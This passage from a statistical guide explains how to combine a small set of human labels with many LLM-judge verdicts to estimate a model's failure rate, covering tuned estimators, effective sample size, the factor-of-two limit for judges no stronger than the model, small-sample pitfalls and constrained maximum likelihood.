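
λ* = Cov(A, H) / [(1 + n/N) Var(A)]

In the running example, λ* is 0.0693 / (1.02 × 0.1324), or about 0.51. The table shows how the standard error depends on the weight.

| Weight λ | Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-only | 2.12 points |
| 0.25 | | 1.79 points |
| 0.51 | Tuned | 1.65 points |
| 0.75 | | 1.76 points |
| 1 | Difference estimator | 2.08 points |
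| 1.30 | Error-rate inversion | 2.62 points |

When N is much larger than n, the best weight equals the gap between the failure rates of flagged and passed outputs, here 52.3 points. If the judge flags ten more of the 200 outputs than its usual rate predicts, those 200 probably contain about five more failures than usual. The tuned estimator therefore subtracts about five failures from the count, while the difference estimator subtracts ten.

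In both of the unlucky samples used earlier, the tuned estimator adjusts the human-only estimate less than the difference estimator does. In the sample with 28 failures, the human-only estimate is 14%, and the tuned estimator lowers it to 12.3%, which removes less of the error than the difference estimator's 10.7%. In the sample with too many false alarms, the human-only estimate is a correct 10%, and the tuned estimator lowers it to 8.6%, which adds less error than the difference estimator's 7.2%. Over many samples, the smaller adjustment gives the lower mean squared error.

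The exact weight matters little. Any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps the standard error below 1.75 points in the example. This helps because the evaluator has to estimate λ* from the paired labels, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them.

### Effective sample size

Putting λ* back into the variance formula gives

Var(θ̂_λ*) = [θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

The first factor is the variance of the human-only estimate, and the second is the share of that variance that remains after the correction. With ρ² = 0.40, that share is about 0.605, so the standard error falls from 2.12 to 1.65 points and the 95% interval narrows from ±4.2 to ±3.2 points.

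The same gain can be expressed in human labels. The effective sample size is the number of labels that would give this variance without a judge:

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)]

In the example it is about 331, so the 10,000 verdicts are worth 131 extra human labels. At five minutes per output, those labels would take people about 11 hours.

More verdicts would add almost nothing. The first 1,000 raise the effective sample size from 200 to 301, the next 9,000 raise it to 331, and an unlimited supply would raise it only to 335. As N grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1, and the ratio of effective to actual labels approaches a ceiling:

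largest multiplier = 1/(1 − ρ²)

The ceiling exists because the judge accounts for only a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels. The judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with the rest, so only more human labels can average it out. The next table shows the effect of combining different judges with 200 human labels when the true failure rate is 10%.

| ρ² | Effective labels with 10,000 verdicts | 95% interval | Effective labels with unlimited verdicts |
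|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±4.2 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 249 | ±3.7 points | 250 |
| 0.4 | 329 | ±3.2 points | 333 |
| 0.6 | 486 | ±2.7 points | 500 |
| 0.8 | 927 | ±1.9 points | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,700 | ±1.4 points | 2,000 |

Most of the gain in effective labels comes at high values of ρ². Raising ρ² from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 80, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 773.

The formula can also be used to plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the number of human labels a study would need without a judge to calculate how many it needs with one. However many outputs the judge grades, the study still needs at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of human labels. Suppose a study would need 200 labels without a judge, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs in all, people need to grade only 65 of them, close to the minimum of 60. A weak judge saves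 few labels. If a study would need 100 labels without a judge and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92. With ρ² = 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

Such a plan requires knowing ρ² beforehand, and Kim estimates it from a pilot study. If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human labels are equivalent to about 126 instead of the intended 200. An evaluator with a small pilot should therefore plan for a ρ² somewhat below the pilot estimate.

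### Why other ways of combining the labels do no better

An evaluator could combine the same labels by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make the observed labels most probable. It uses the four cells of the table of paired labels and the number of judge-only outputs that were flagged. The unconstrained form sets no limits on the judge's error rates.

Another approach comes from the theory of efficient influence functions. An influence function describes how much each observation shifts an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to an estimate with the smallest possible variance in large samples. In practice, the evaluator translates each verdict into a failure rate. In the typical sample from the running example, the judge flags 31 of the paired outputs, 17 of them failures, and passes 169, 3 of them failures. A flag therefore counts as 17/31, or 0.548 of a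 failure, and a pass counts as 3/169, or 0.018. With 1,570 flags among the 10,000 judge-only outputs, the average over all 10,200 outputs is

(1,601 × 0.548 + 8,599 × 0.018) / 10,200 = 10.1%

The full method also adds the average remaining error on the paired outputs, but this is zero here because the two rates come from those same outputs.

The tuned estimator also gives 10.1%. It multiplies the 0.2-point gap between the judge's flag rates by a weight, estimated at 0.52 in this sample, and adds the result to the human-only estimate of 10.0%. Maximum likelihood gives the same figure because it also amounts to estimating how often the judge flags and how often each verdict goes with a failure.

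Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels, the optimally tuned estimator, unconstrained maximum likelihood and the efficient-influence-function estimator all have the same large-sample variance, which is the lowest these data allow without further assumptions. The tuned estimator does as well as the other two because its assumption that the failure rate is a straight-line function of the verdict always holds for a yes-or-no judge. Such a judge has only two possible verdicts, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

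Dorner and colleagues prove a matching result that holds even for small samples. No unbiased estimator that uses only the two sets of labels can have a lower variance than the tuned estimator with weight λ*. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. To get a lower variance, an evaluator must therefore use other information, such as the content of the outputs or a more detailed score from the judge, or accept some bias.

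The methods can differ when the judge gives more detailed scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that scored outputs 1, 2 or 3. Outputs scored 1 or 2 had a true average quality equal to their score, and the researchers varied the average for outputs scored 3 from 3 to 9. When that average was 3, true quality rose in a straight line with the score, and all the corrections gave equally wide intervals. As the average increased, all of them still had correct coverage, but the methods that learned a separate average for each score, or fitted a curve, gave narrower intervals than the tuned estimator. An evaluator whose judge gives ratings should therefore check whether the human labels rise evenly with the rating.

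In the same researchers' simulations with yes-or-no labels, the judges were right 60% to 80% of the time, and the tuned estimator's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the difference estimator's. On their Chatbot Arena comparisons, tuning cut the average width of the 90% intervals to between 27 and 30 points, still slightly wider than the human labels alone would give. In theory, tuning is guaranteed to do no harm only in large samples, and these samples had fewer than 50 human labels.

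### A judge no better than the model

The case that matters most to developers is the evaluation of a new model that is at least as capable as the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels, even with unlimited verdicts.

In terms of failure rates, the theorem assumes that the judge disagrees with the human label at least as often as the model fails, but no more than half the time:

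θ ≤ 1 − r ≤ 0.5

Here r is the judge's agreement with people. On yes-or-no questions, the judge grades by answering the questions itself, so r is its accuracy, and the assumption means that the judge answers no better than the model. On other tasks, the comparison makes sense only if grading an output is about as hard as producing a good one. The theorem also assumes that people grade a random sample and that the estimator is unbiased. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2.

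The original proof for yes-or-no verdicts uses calculus to check every combination of error rates that could give the largest ρ². The version for continuous scores is easier to understand. Suppose the judge gives each output a calibrated probability p of being a failure, so that 30% of the outputs with p = 0.3 are failures. Among outputs with the same p, the human label has variance p(1 − p). Averaging this over all outputs gives the variance that the judge leaves unexplained, (1 − ρ²)θ(1 − θ).

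Now turn each probability into a verdict by lottery, flagging the output with probability p. The lottery disagrees with the human label when it flags an acceptable output or passes a failure, which happens with probability (1 − p)p + p(1 − p), or 2p(1 − p). Its overall disagreement rate D is therefore twice the unexplained variance:

(1 − ρ²)θ(1 − θ) = D/2

If D is at least θ, then

1 − ρ² ≥ 1/[2(1 − θ)] > 1/2

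The judge leaves more than half the variance unexplained, so the multiplier is below 2. For yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator first translates each verdict into a failure rate, as before. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge meets the original assumption, D ≥ θ still holds after this translation.

The theorem is slightly weaker for continuous scores. It covers only the tuned estimator, not every unbiased one, and the comparison with the model's failure rate uses D calculated after recalibrating the scores.

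The yes-or-no version of the theorem does not quite apply to the running example, because the judge disagrees with people on 8.7% of outputs, slightly less than the model's 10% failure rate. But D is 10.7%, so the continuous version applies and the limit of two holds. The actual ceiling in this example is 1.68.

A judge comes close to doubling the labels only when the model fails very rarely and the judge catches every failure while raising exactly as many false alarms as there are failures. Such a judge has a ceiling of 1.98 when the failure rate is 1%, and 1.8 when it is 10%.

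Other judges that meet the assumption can be nearly useless. If a model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong, the multiplier cannot exceed 1.125. This is the arrangement that reverses rankings in the earlier example, where ρ² for model A is only about 0.01.

High agreement does not prevent this. If a model fails 5% of the time, a judge that flags 5% of outputs at random has no bias and agrees with people on 90.5% of them, but it saves no human labels. Youden's index is more informative, because Dorner and colleagues show that for any judge better than chance

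4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

For the judge in the example, the limits are 0.21 and 0.77. In the researchers' experiments, the true multiplier was usually much closer to the lower limit.

### Experiments on older models

In 2024, Dorner and colleagues tested the theorem on models that are now outdated. On MMLU, each judge answered the questions itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. The researchers measured ρ² between the resulting grades and the correct ones, then calculated the largest possible multiplier. This maximum was above two only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. For every other pair it was below two, often well below, even when the judge was the stronger model.

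They also used MT-Bench, a set of prompts on which experts compare the answers of two chatbots. With GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the multiplier stayed below two even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

The multiplier rose for every model when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability it assigned to each MMLU answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. It remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It went slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

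A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier was below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

The measured values describe old models on a few benchmarks, and current judges may do better on the same tasks. The theorem applies to any generation of models, provided the judge errs at least as often as the model being evaluated. This is a real possibility each time a laboratory evaluates its best model.

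### When a judge can do better

An extension of the theorem covers judges that err less often than the model. If the judge's disagreement rate is at least ε times the model's failure rate, with ε between 0 and 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge that errs half as often as the model could at most quadruple the effective number of human labels, and one that errs a tenth as often could at most multiply it by 20. A particular judge may fall far short of these limits.

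The simplest way to get such a judge is to use a stronger model. Many applications run on small, cheap models, and a company can have a leading model grade their outputs.

A judge no more capable than the model can also escape the limit if checking an output is easier than producing a good one. Dorner and colleagues mention such tasks, and also tasks with enough data to train a specialized judge. A reference answer can have the same effect, because a judge that has the correct solution to a hard mathematics problem only has to compare it with the model's answer. Suppose a model fails on 30% of the problems, and a judge with reference answers has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. Then ρ² is 0.86, and 200 human labels combined with 10,000 judge verdicts estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 1,300 human labels alone.

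But the advantage depends on the failure rate. If the same judge graded a model that fails on 1% of problems, it would err three times as often as the model. Then ρ² would be 0.23, and the 200 human labels would be worth about 260. So a judge of rare safety failures can be right 97% of the time and still be subject to the factor-of-two limit.

### Savings in practice

Arawjo measured the savings in simulations of tests for a difference between two groups. In each simulation, a judge graded 1,000 outputs and people graded a small share of them. Arawjo then calculated how many human labels a test using only human labels would need to have the same chance of detecting a real difference as the corrected test. When ρ² was 0.4, it needed 1.57 times as many as the corrected test on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. When ρ² was 0.6, it needed about 2.3 times as many. These figures are close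 to the theoretical ones. When ρ² was about 0.2, it needed only 6% more in the setting least favourable to the corrected test.

Arawjo therefore advises evaluators to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not to use a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. In these simulations, the two thresholds correspond to a Cohen's κ of about 0.6 and 0.43. The running example's judge, with ρ² = 0.40 and κ = 0.61, only just reaches the higher threshold.

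An evaluator who knows only a published κ can square it to get a lower limit for ρ² in the population where κ was measured. This works for yes-or-no labels and a judge better than chance, because κ is then never larger than the correlation ρ. The two are equal when the judge and the human graders flag the same share of outputs. In the example, κ² is 0.37.

The thresholds are rules of thumb for when the extra work is worthwhile, and costs can shift them. With 1,000 human labels at five minutes each, a judge with ρ² = 0.2 could in theory save up to 200 labels, or almost 17 hours of grading. That could justify using the judge if a team already has it running. With 30 labels, the same judge could save at most six.

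*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) estimated how many of the top four results for a shopping query were relevant, using 30 queries graded by people and 60,000 graded by a model. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the standard error fell from 4.45 points to 3.50, about what 48 human-graded queries would give without a judge. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, it fell to 3.86, and the grading cost $79 instead of $946. A specialized ranking model, which gave low scores to many relevant products, reduced it only to 4.26.

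The size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison, the paper reports a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 60,000 queries, which is no improvement, but 3.45 with only 300 queries. In theory, more verdicts should not make a properly weighted estimate worse, so chance or a change in the set-up may explain the difference. Divekar and Majumder conclude that, beyond about 100 judged queries per human-graded one, a team gains more from extra human labels than from extra verdicts. The effective sample size formula supports this, since a ratio of 100 to 1 already gives N/(N + n) = 0.99.

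The researchers also used the method at Amazon to choose between three versions of a shopping search in India, with 100 queries graded by humans and about 8,400 graded by the judge. The version that translated and corrected customers' queries ranked first. In a live trial, it raised daily sales by 4.07%, compared with 1.74% for the runner-up. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, credits the correction with distinguishing versions that the judge alone could not tell apart. But under the stricter definition of relevance, the 100 human-graded queries alone gave the same ranking. The live trial therefore supports the choice of version but doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were needed to make it.

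Websites that rank models by human votes face a harder version of the problem, because they often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes. Their rankings can still be very imprecise. In October 2026, the plausible ranks for the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of one such site, Arena, ran from 1 to 29. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned estimator to this setting, with a separate weight for each pair of models and a correction for unequal chances of selection. In large samples, the extended estimator's variance is never higher than that of the comparable estimate from human votes alone, and in simulations it cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. A better judge also lets the site choose fewer comparisons at random, but Sargent and colleagues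 prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep collecting human votes on some randomly chosen comparisons.

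## Whether the combined estimate beats both

A combined estimate is supposed to have a lower mean squared error and a narrower interval than both the judge-only and the human-only estimates. In the running example, the tuned estimator does so in three of the four comparisons. Its RMSE is 1.65 points, lower than the judge-only estimate's 5.71 and the human-only estimate's 2.12. Its 95% interval of ±3.2 points is narrower than the human-only ±4.2 but much wider than the judge-only ±0.7.

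The combined estimate beats both in that example, but not for every judge, failure rate and sample size. At a true failure rate of 35%, the same judge's errors cancel, so its uncorrected rate has an RMSE of 0.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the tuned estimator. The judge-only estimate can also have the lower RMSE when the errors only roughly cancel. With a failure rate of 10% and a TPR of 85%, this happens whenever the FPR is between about 0.6% and 3.1%. In that range the judge's bias is at most 1.3 points, which is too small to measure reliably with 200 paired labels. A judge that flags outputs at random adds no information, so the tuned estimator can at best tie with the human labels.

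The general case for the tuned estimator therefore depends on its premises. There are five:

1. People grade a random sample of the outputs. The judge's flag rate on that sample then differs from its rate on the other outputs only by chance, and the adjustment averages zero.
2. The human labels are correct, so the share of failures among them averages θ.
3. The judge is informative, meaning that its labels are correlated with the human ones. This correlation is the only source of the gain in precision.
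4. There are enough paired labels to estimate the weight λ. A badly estimated weight adds noise of its own.
5. Nobody has adjusted the judge on the paired labels. Its errors on them are then typical of its errors elsewhere.

The tuned estimate is centred on the true rate if the items for human labelling are chosen at random, the labels are correct and the judge is unadjusted. Its variance is lower than that of the human-only estimate if the judge is informative and the weight is well estimated. When all five conditions hold, the tuned estimate has a lower MSE and a narrower interval than the human-only estimate. For it to have a lower MSE than the judge-only estimate too, the judge's bias must also be larger, roughly, than the tuned estimate's standard error. In the example, the bias is 5.7 points and the standard error is 1.65.

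Adding a judge doesn't correct errors in the human labels. With the graders from the earlier example, who wrongly flag 3% of acceptable outputs, the human-only and tuned estimates both average 12.7%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the graders', the tuned interval is narrower around the same wrong figure, so it contains the true rate about 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the human-only interval. Arawjo warns that the quality of the human labels matters more when there are fewer of them.

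### Whether there are enough labels to set the weight

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) says that the tuned estimator's intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", where "classical" means human-only. It later calls the method "essentially never worse" than the human-only or difference estimator. The proofs describe what happens as the number of human labels grows without limit, but evaluators most want a judge's help when they have few human labels.

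The same few labels are used both to estimate the failure rate and to decide how much weight to give the judge. Mani and colleagues question whether a sample too small to estimate the failure rate is large enough to set that weight. They answer with an exact formula for the variance of a cross-fitted version of the estimator. Cross-fitting splits the paired labels into two halves. The evaluator estimates the weight from one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The estimate is exactly unbiased because neither half is used to set its own weight.

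Write C for the covariance of the human and judge labels, V for the variance of the judge's labels, and Ĉ for the covariance estimated from half of the paired labels. With yes-or-no labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the formula is

Var(θ̂) = Var(H)/n − C²/(nV) + E[(Ĉ − C)²]/(nV) + 2C²(1 − 2q)²/(n²V²)

The first term is the variance of the human labels alone, and the second is the variance that the judge would remove if it were given the ideal weight. The third is the variance added by getting the weight wrong. The fourth arises because each half helps to set the other's weight, which makes the two results slightly dependent. If the third and fourth terms add up to more than the second, the evaluator would have done better to use the human labels alone.

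For normally distributed (Gaussian) labels, the last term is zero, and a covariance estimated from m labels has an expected squared error of (C² + V × Var(H))/(m − 1). The judge then helps if

C² > (C² + V × Var(H)) / (m − 1)

(m − 2)C² > V × Var(H)

|ρ| > 1/√(m − 2)

For the cross-fitted estimator, m is n/2. The ordinary single-sample version uses all the labels for both purposes, so m is n and the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2). With 20 human labels, the thresholds are 0.35 for the cross-fitted version and 0.24 for the single-sample one. With 200 labels, they are 0.10 and 0.07. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.63, well above all four thresholds.

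Mani and colleagues suggest the Gaussian rule as a general rule of thumb, but it is too optimistic when failures are uncommon. The table shows the smallest even number of human labels at which the cross-fitted estimator beats the human-only one, calculated with both the rule and the exact formula. It uses the running example's judge at four failure rates.

| True failure rate | Correlation ρ | Labels needed, Gaussian rule | Labels needed, exact formula |
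|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 8 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 10 | 28 |
| 2% | 0.37 | 20 | 132 |

In every row, the number of graded outputs given by the exact formula would include two or three failures on average. At least for this judge, the number of failures people find is a better guide than the number of outputs they grade. With only one or two failures in each half, a single missed or caught failure can change the weight a lot.

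Past the break-even point, the gain grows gradually with the number of labels. At a failure rate of 10%, cross-fitting with 20 labels gives a variance 13% higher than using the human labels alone. With 30 labels the variance is 5% lower, with 50 it is 19% lower, and with 200 it is 35% lower. If the weight were known exactly, the variance would be 40% lower at any sample size. So the premise holds comfortably in the running example, where estimating the weight raises the standard error only from 1.65 to about 1.72 points.

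This agrees with an illustration by Mani and colleagues, who worked out which method was best for each of a range of plausible yes-or-no judges. With 20 human labels, no method was best for every judge, but with 50, the tuned estimator was.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, had already found that the tuned estimator can do worse than human labels alone when those labels are scarce. They explain that the weight can be treated as the slope of a regression line through the paired labels, and that a slope fitted to a few points is unreliable.

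### Why small-sample intervals come out too narrow

Without cross-fitting, the estimate is also biased, by −C(1 − 2q)/(nV) for yes-or-no labels. A sample with unusually many flags tends to produce a high estimated weight, so the estimator lowers the estimate too much in those samples and raises it too little in samples with few flags. For uncommon failures, this makes the model look safer than it is. In the running example, the bias is only −0.2 points with 200 labels but −1.8 points with 20, so a model that fails 10% of the time would appear on average to fail 8.2% of the time.

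The other problem is the interval. The usual formula treats the estimated weight as if the evaluator had known it all along, which gives an estimated variance of

[Var(H) − Ĉ²/V] / n

with Var(H) also estimated from the sample. Because Ĉ² cannot be negative, this is never larger than the estimated variance of the human labels alone. The interval therefore looks like an improvement even with a judge that guesses at random. Suppose the labels are normally distributed, the judge is useless and there are 20 human labels. The true variance is then about 5% higher than without the judge, but the reported one is on average about 5% lower.

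Mani and colleagues tested both versions on data that Angelopoulos and colleagues had used, with predictions based on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The predictions correlated well with the true labels (0.81). They repeatedly drew small samples and compared each estimate with the average over the full dataset. The cross-fitted estimator had a lower MSE than the labels alone only with about 20 or more labels, and the single-sample version only with about 10 or more. By the Gaussian rule, 8 and 4 would have been enough.

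With 20 labels, the single-sample version's nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 87% of the time. If the errors were normal and centred on the true value, the intervals would have to be about 30% wider to reach 95%. The cross-fitted intervals were wider and matched the coverage of the human-only intervals, but the single-sample version's point estimates tended to have lower MSE than the cross-fitted ones.

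Cross-fitting is the simplest remedy to justify, but it estimates each weight from only half of the labels. Eyre and Madras replace the ordinary regression slope with more robust versions that vary less in small samples. Shen and colleagues, unlike Arawjo, limit the judge's error rates, which introduces some bias.

Arawjo keeps all the labels together and makes the weight more cautious. The software draws 800 new samples from the paired labels, with replacement, and estimates the weight in each. It then moves the original weight towards τ, the share of those samples in which the weight is at least 0.5:

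λ = wλ̂ + (1 − w)τ, where w = n/(n + 20)

Suppose 20 labels give a weight of 0.9, but only 70% of the new samples give a weight of 0.5 or more. Then w is one half and the weight falls to 0.8. With 200 labels, w is 0.91 and the weight hardly changes. Arawjo first tried moving the weight towards a fixed value. Moving it towards 0 wasted the information from good judges, and moving it towards 1 made estimates that used a poor judge worse than estimates that used no judge.

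The method also widens the interval to reflect uncertainty about the weight, by adding (Ā_N − Ā_n)² × Var(λ̂) to the variance. This term grows with the gap between the judge's flag rates on the two samples, because a larger gap means an error in the weight changes the estimate more.

In Arawjo's simulations with randomly chosen labels, cross-fitting kept false positives slightly closer to the intended 5%, but its intervals were wider. When both methods had the same false-positive rate, cross-fitting was no better at detecting real differences. These are the developer's own tests, and Arawjo acknowledges that the cautious weight slightly reduces power when the judge is very good.

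Requiring a minimum number of labels is a cruder safeguard. Arawjo's software will not correct a judge with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each model or prompt being compared. Thirty labels are ample when the failure rate is near 50%. In the running example, they are barely past the cross-fitted estimator's break-even point, and at a failure rate of 2% they are far short of it.

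A small sample can also show perfect agreement by luck. The judge in the example disagrees with people on 8.7% of outputs, but in about one of every 15 samples of 30 outputs, it would agree with them on all 30. The evaluator would then find no error to correct and would report a failure rate close to 15.7%, give or take 0.7 points. For such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to the paired labels, one a false alarm and the other a missed failure. This leaves the measured bias at zero but widens the difference estimator's interval to nearly ±9 points, which more fairly reflects what 30 labels can establish.

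### Judges adjusted on the same labels

Evaluators often improve a judge by reading where it disagrees with human labels and rewriting its prompt. If they later use the same labels to correct the judge's estimate of the failure rate, they bias the corrected estimate.

In the earlier example, where the rewriting lowers the judge's FPR to 5% on the paired outputs but not elsewhere, the difference estimator averages 12.7%. The tuned estimator makes a smaller adjustment and averages 11.7%, which is still too high. The judge's apparent improvement also raises the measured ρ² from 0.40 to 0.51, so the interval shrinks to ±2.9 points and covers the true rate only about 80% of the time.

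Arawjo counts even an informal change, such as adjusting the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements, as cheating comparable to p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until it gives a significant result. To avoid this, the evaluator can set aside some labelled outputs for improving the judge before anyone looks at the data, or collect them in a pilot study. If the judge turns out to be poor, the evaluator may drop it or improve it, but must use other data to improve it.

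If a team uses 50 of its 200 labels to improve the judge, 150 remain for the correction. With the original judge, those 150 would give a standard error of 1.90 points, compared with 1.65 from all 200. To bring the error back to 1.65, the new prompt would have to raise ρ² from 0.40 to about 0.55. Halving the judge's FPR from 8% to 4% would be just enough.

Cross-fitting can avoid this sacrifice when a program adjusts the judge. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (November 2026) describes the procedure for a predictor fitted to the labelled data. The labels are divided into groups, and each fitted predictor's errors are measured only on the group left out of its training. With 200 paired outputs in five groups of 40, the evaluator would fit five judges, each on 160 outputs, and test each on the remaining 40. All five would also grade the 10,000 other outputs, and the evaluator would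 average their flag rates. In large samples, fitting the predictor this way doesn't meaningfully reduce precision. Cross-fitting is harder to do by hand, because a person who has seen one group's disagreements can't forget them when writing the next prompt.

*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which the same labels were used to fit the predictor and to compute the correction. With a tenth of the observations labeled, nominal 95% intervals had about 87% coverage. Coverage approached 95% only when four-tenths were labeled. Either cross-fitting or a corrected variance formula brought coverage to within about a percentage point of 95% throughout.

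### Comparing widths at equal coverage

The judge-only interval is the narrowest in the running example, but its coverage of the true failure rate is practically zero. Accepting lower coverage makes any interval narrower, so comparing widths is informative only when the intervals have the same coverage. For this reason, Chen and colleagues left out the judge-only intervals when they compared widths in simulations.

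Their tests on Chatbot Arena votes show how unpredictable those intervals are. When GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its errors happened to cancel, and the judge-only intervals almost always contained the true win rate. When GPT-4o mini judged the same pair, the intervals never contained it. Neither judge's intervals ever contained the true win rate when the opponent was Qwen3-235B. The tuned estimator's coverage was close to the intended 90% in every case.

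An evaluator has to widen the judge-only interval to allow for the judge's bias before comparing it with the others. Agreement of 91.3% guarantees only that the bias is at most 8.7 points in either direction. Allowing for that much bias with the method of Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon gives an interval of ±9.3 points, from 6.4% to 25.0%. This is more than twice as wide as the human-only interval and nearly three times as wide as the tuned one. The calculation also assumes that the true agreement rate is 91.3%. With 200 paired labels, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, which would make the interval even wider.

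If the evaluator could guarantee a tighter limit of 2.6 points on the judge's bias, the judge-only interval would be as narrow as the tuned one. But the judge in the example has a bias of 5.7 points, so that guarantee would be false.

The claim about width therefore holds only for intervals that achieve their stated coverage. Among those, the tuned interval is the narrowest in the example. Chen and colleagues calculate intervals on the log-odds scale, which improves coverage near 0% and 100%. Calculated this way, the tuned interval for an estimate of 10% runs from 7.2% to 13.7%, extending further above the estimate than below it.

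The table compares the estimators for 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, with values in percentage points. The first tuned row assumes the evaluator knows the best weight. Unconstrained maximum likelihood and the efficient-influence-function estimator match that row in large samples. A dash means the method has no valid interval without a limit on the judge's bias.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | RMSE | 95% half-width |
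|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.2 |
| Judge-only | 5.7 | 0.36 | 5.71 | 0.7 as usually reported, 9.3 allowing for bias |
| Average, size of bias known | 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.99 | 3.9 |
| Average, bias estimated | 0.7 | 2.26 | 2.37 | – |
| Test for bias, then choose | 0.7 | 3.08 | 3.16 | – |
| Soft threshold | 2.6 | 1.97 | 3.29 | – |
| Difference estimator | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.1 |
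| Error-rate inversion | under 0.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 5.1 |
| Tuned, best weight known | 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.2 |
| Tuned, cross-fitted | 0 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 3.4 |

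## Accepting some bias: limits on the judge's error rates

To beat the tuned estimator with yes-or-no labels alone, an evaluator has to use outside knowledge, which can bias the estimate if it is wrong. The evaluator often knows something about the judge, perhaps from its record on similar outputs. Shen and colleagues use this knowledge in a method called constrained maximum likelihood, first posted in April 2026. They fit θ, TPR and FPR together while keeping TPR and FPR within set limits.

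### Six counts and three unknowns

The method needs only six counts, four from the paired labels and two from the outputs that only the judge graded. The table shows them for the typical sample in the running example.

| Outputs | Outcome | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Failure, flagged | θ × TPR | 17 |
| Paired | Failure, passed | θ × (1 − TPR) | 3 |
| Paired | Acceptable, flagged | (1 − θ) × FPR | 14 |
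| Paired | Acceptable, passed | (1 − θ) × (1 − FPR) | 166 |
| Judge-only | Flagged | q = FPR + Jθ | 1,570 |
| Judge-only | Passed | 1 − q | 8,430 |

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of its count. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

log L = 17 log(θ × TPR) + 3 log(θ(1 − TPR)) + 14 log((1 − θ)FPR) + 166 log((1 − θ)(1 − FPR)) + 1,570 log q + 8,430 log(1 − q)

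The unconstrained fit maximizes this sum over all values of θ, TPR and FPR, while the constrained fit restricts TPR and FPR to values within the limits. Shen and colleagues start from the rates in the paired labels and adjust all three values in small steps that increase the sum. If a step takes TPR or FPR past a limit, they reset it to that limit. In their simulations, the estimates settled after about 200 steps.

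The source of the limits has changed between versions of the work. The earlier version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, assumed "known bounds on judge performance statistics". Most of its experiments centred the limits on the judge's true rates, calculated from the full dataset, which an evaluator would not have. In the running example, limits within 5% of the true value would keep the FPR between 7.6% and 8.4%.

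The latest version calculates the limits from the paired labels, using 75% credible intervals. A credible interval contains the unknown rate with a stated probability, given the data and a prior (a distribution describing beliefs before seeing the data). Suppose the evaluator uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The judge caught 17 of 20 failures, so the limits on TPR are about 72% and 91%. It flagged 14 of 180 acceptable outputs, so the limits on FPR are about 6.0% and 10.6%.

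These limits are loose. With a flag rate of 15.7%, they allow any failure rate from about 6.4% to 14.7%. The unconstrained fit gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 7.9%, both well inside the limits, so the constrained fit gives the same estimate of θ, 10.1%. The limits on FPR would change the estimate in only about one sample in ten.

### What known error rates would be worth

The theorems of Shen and colleagues cover the extreme case in which the evaluator fixes TPR and FPR at single values. If those values are correct, the large-sample variance is

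Var(θ̂) = 1 / (I_H + I_J)

I_H = n / [θ(1 − θ)] = 200 / 0.09 = 2,222

I_J = N J² / [q(1 − q)] = 10,000 × 0.593 / 0.132 = 44,800

I_H and I_J measure the information about θ in the human labels and in the judge-only verdicts. Their sum is about 47,000, which gives a standard error of 0.46 points, compared with 1.65 for the unconstrained fit.

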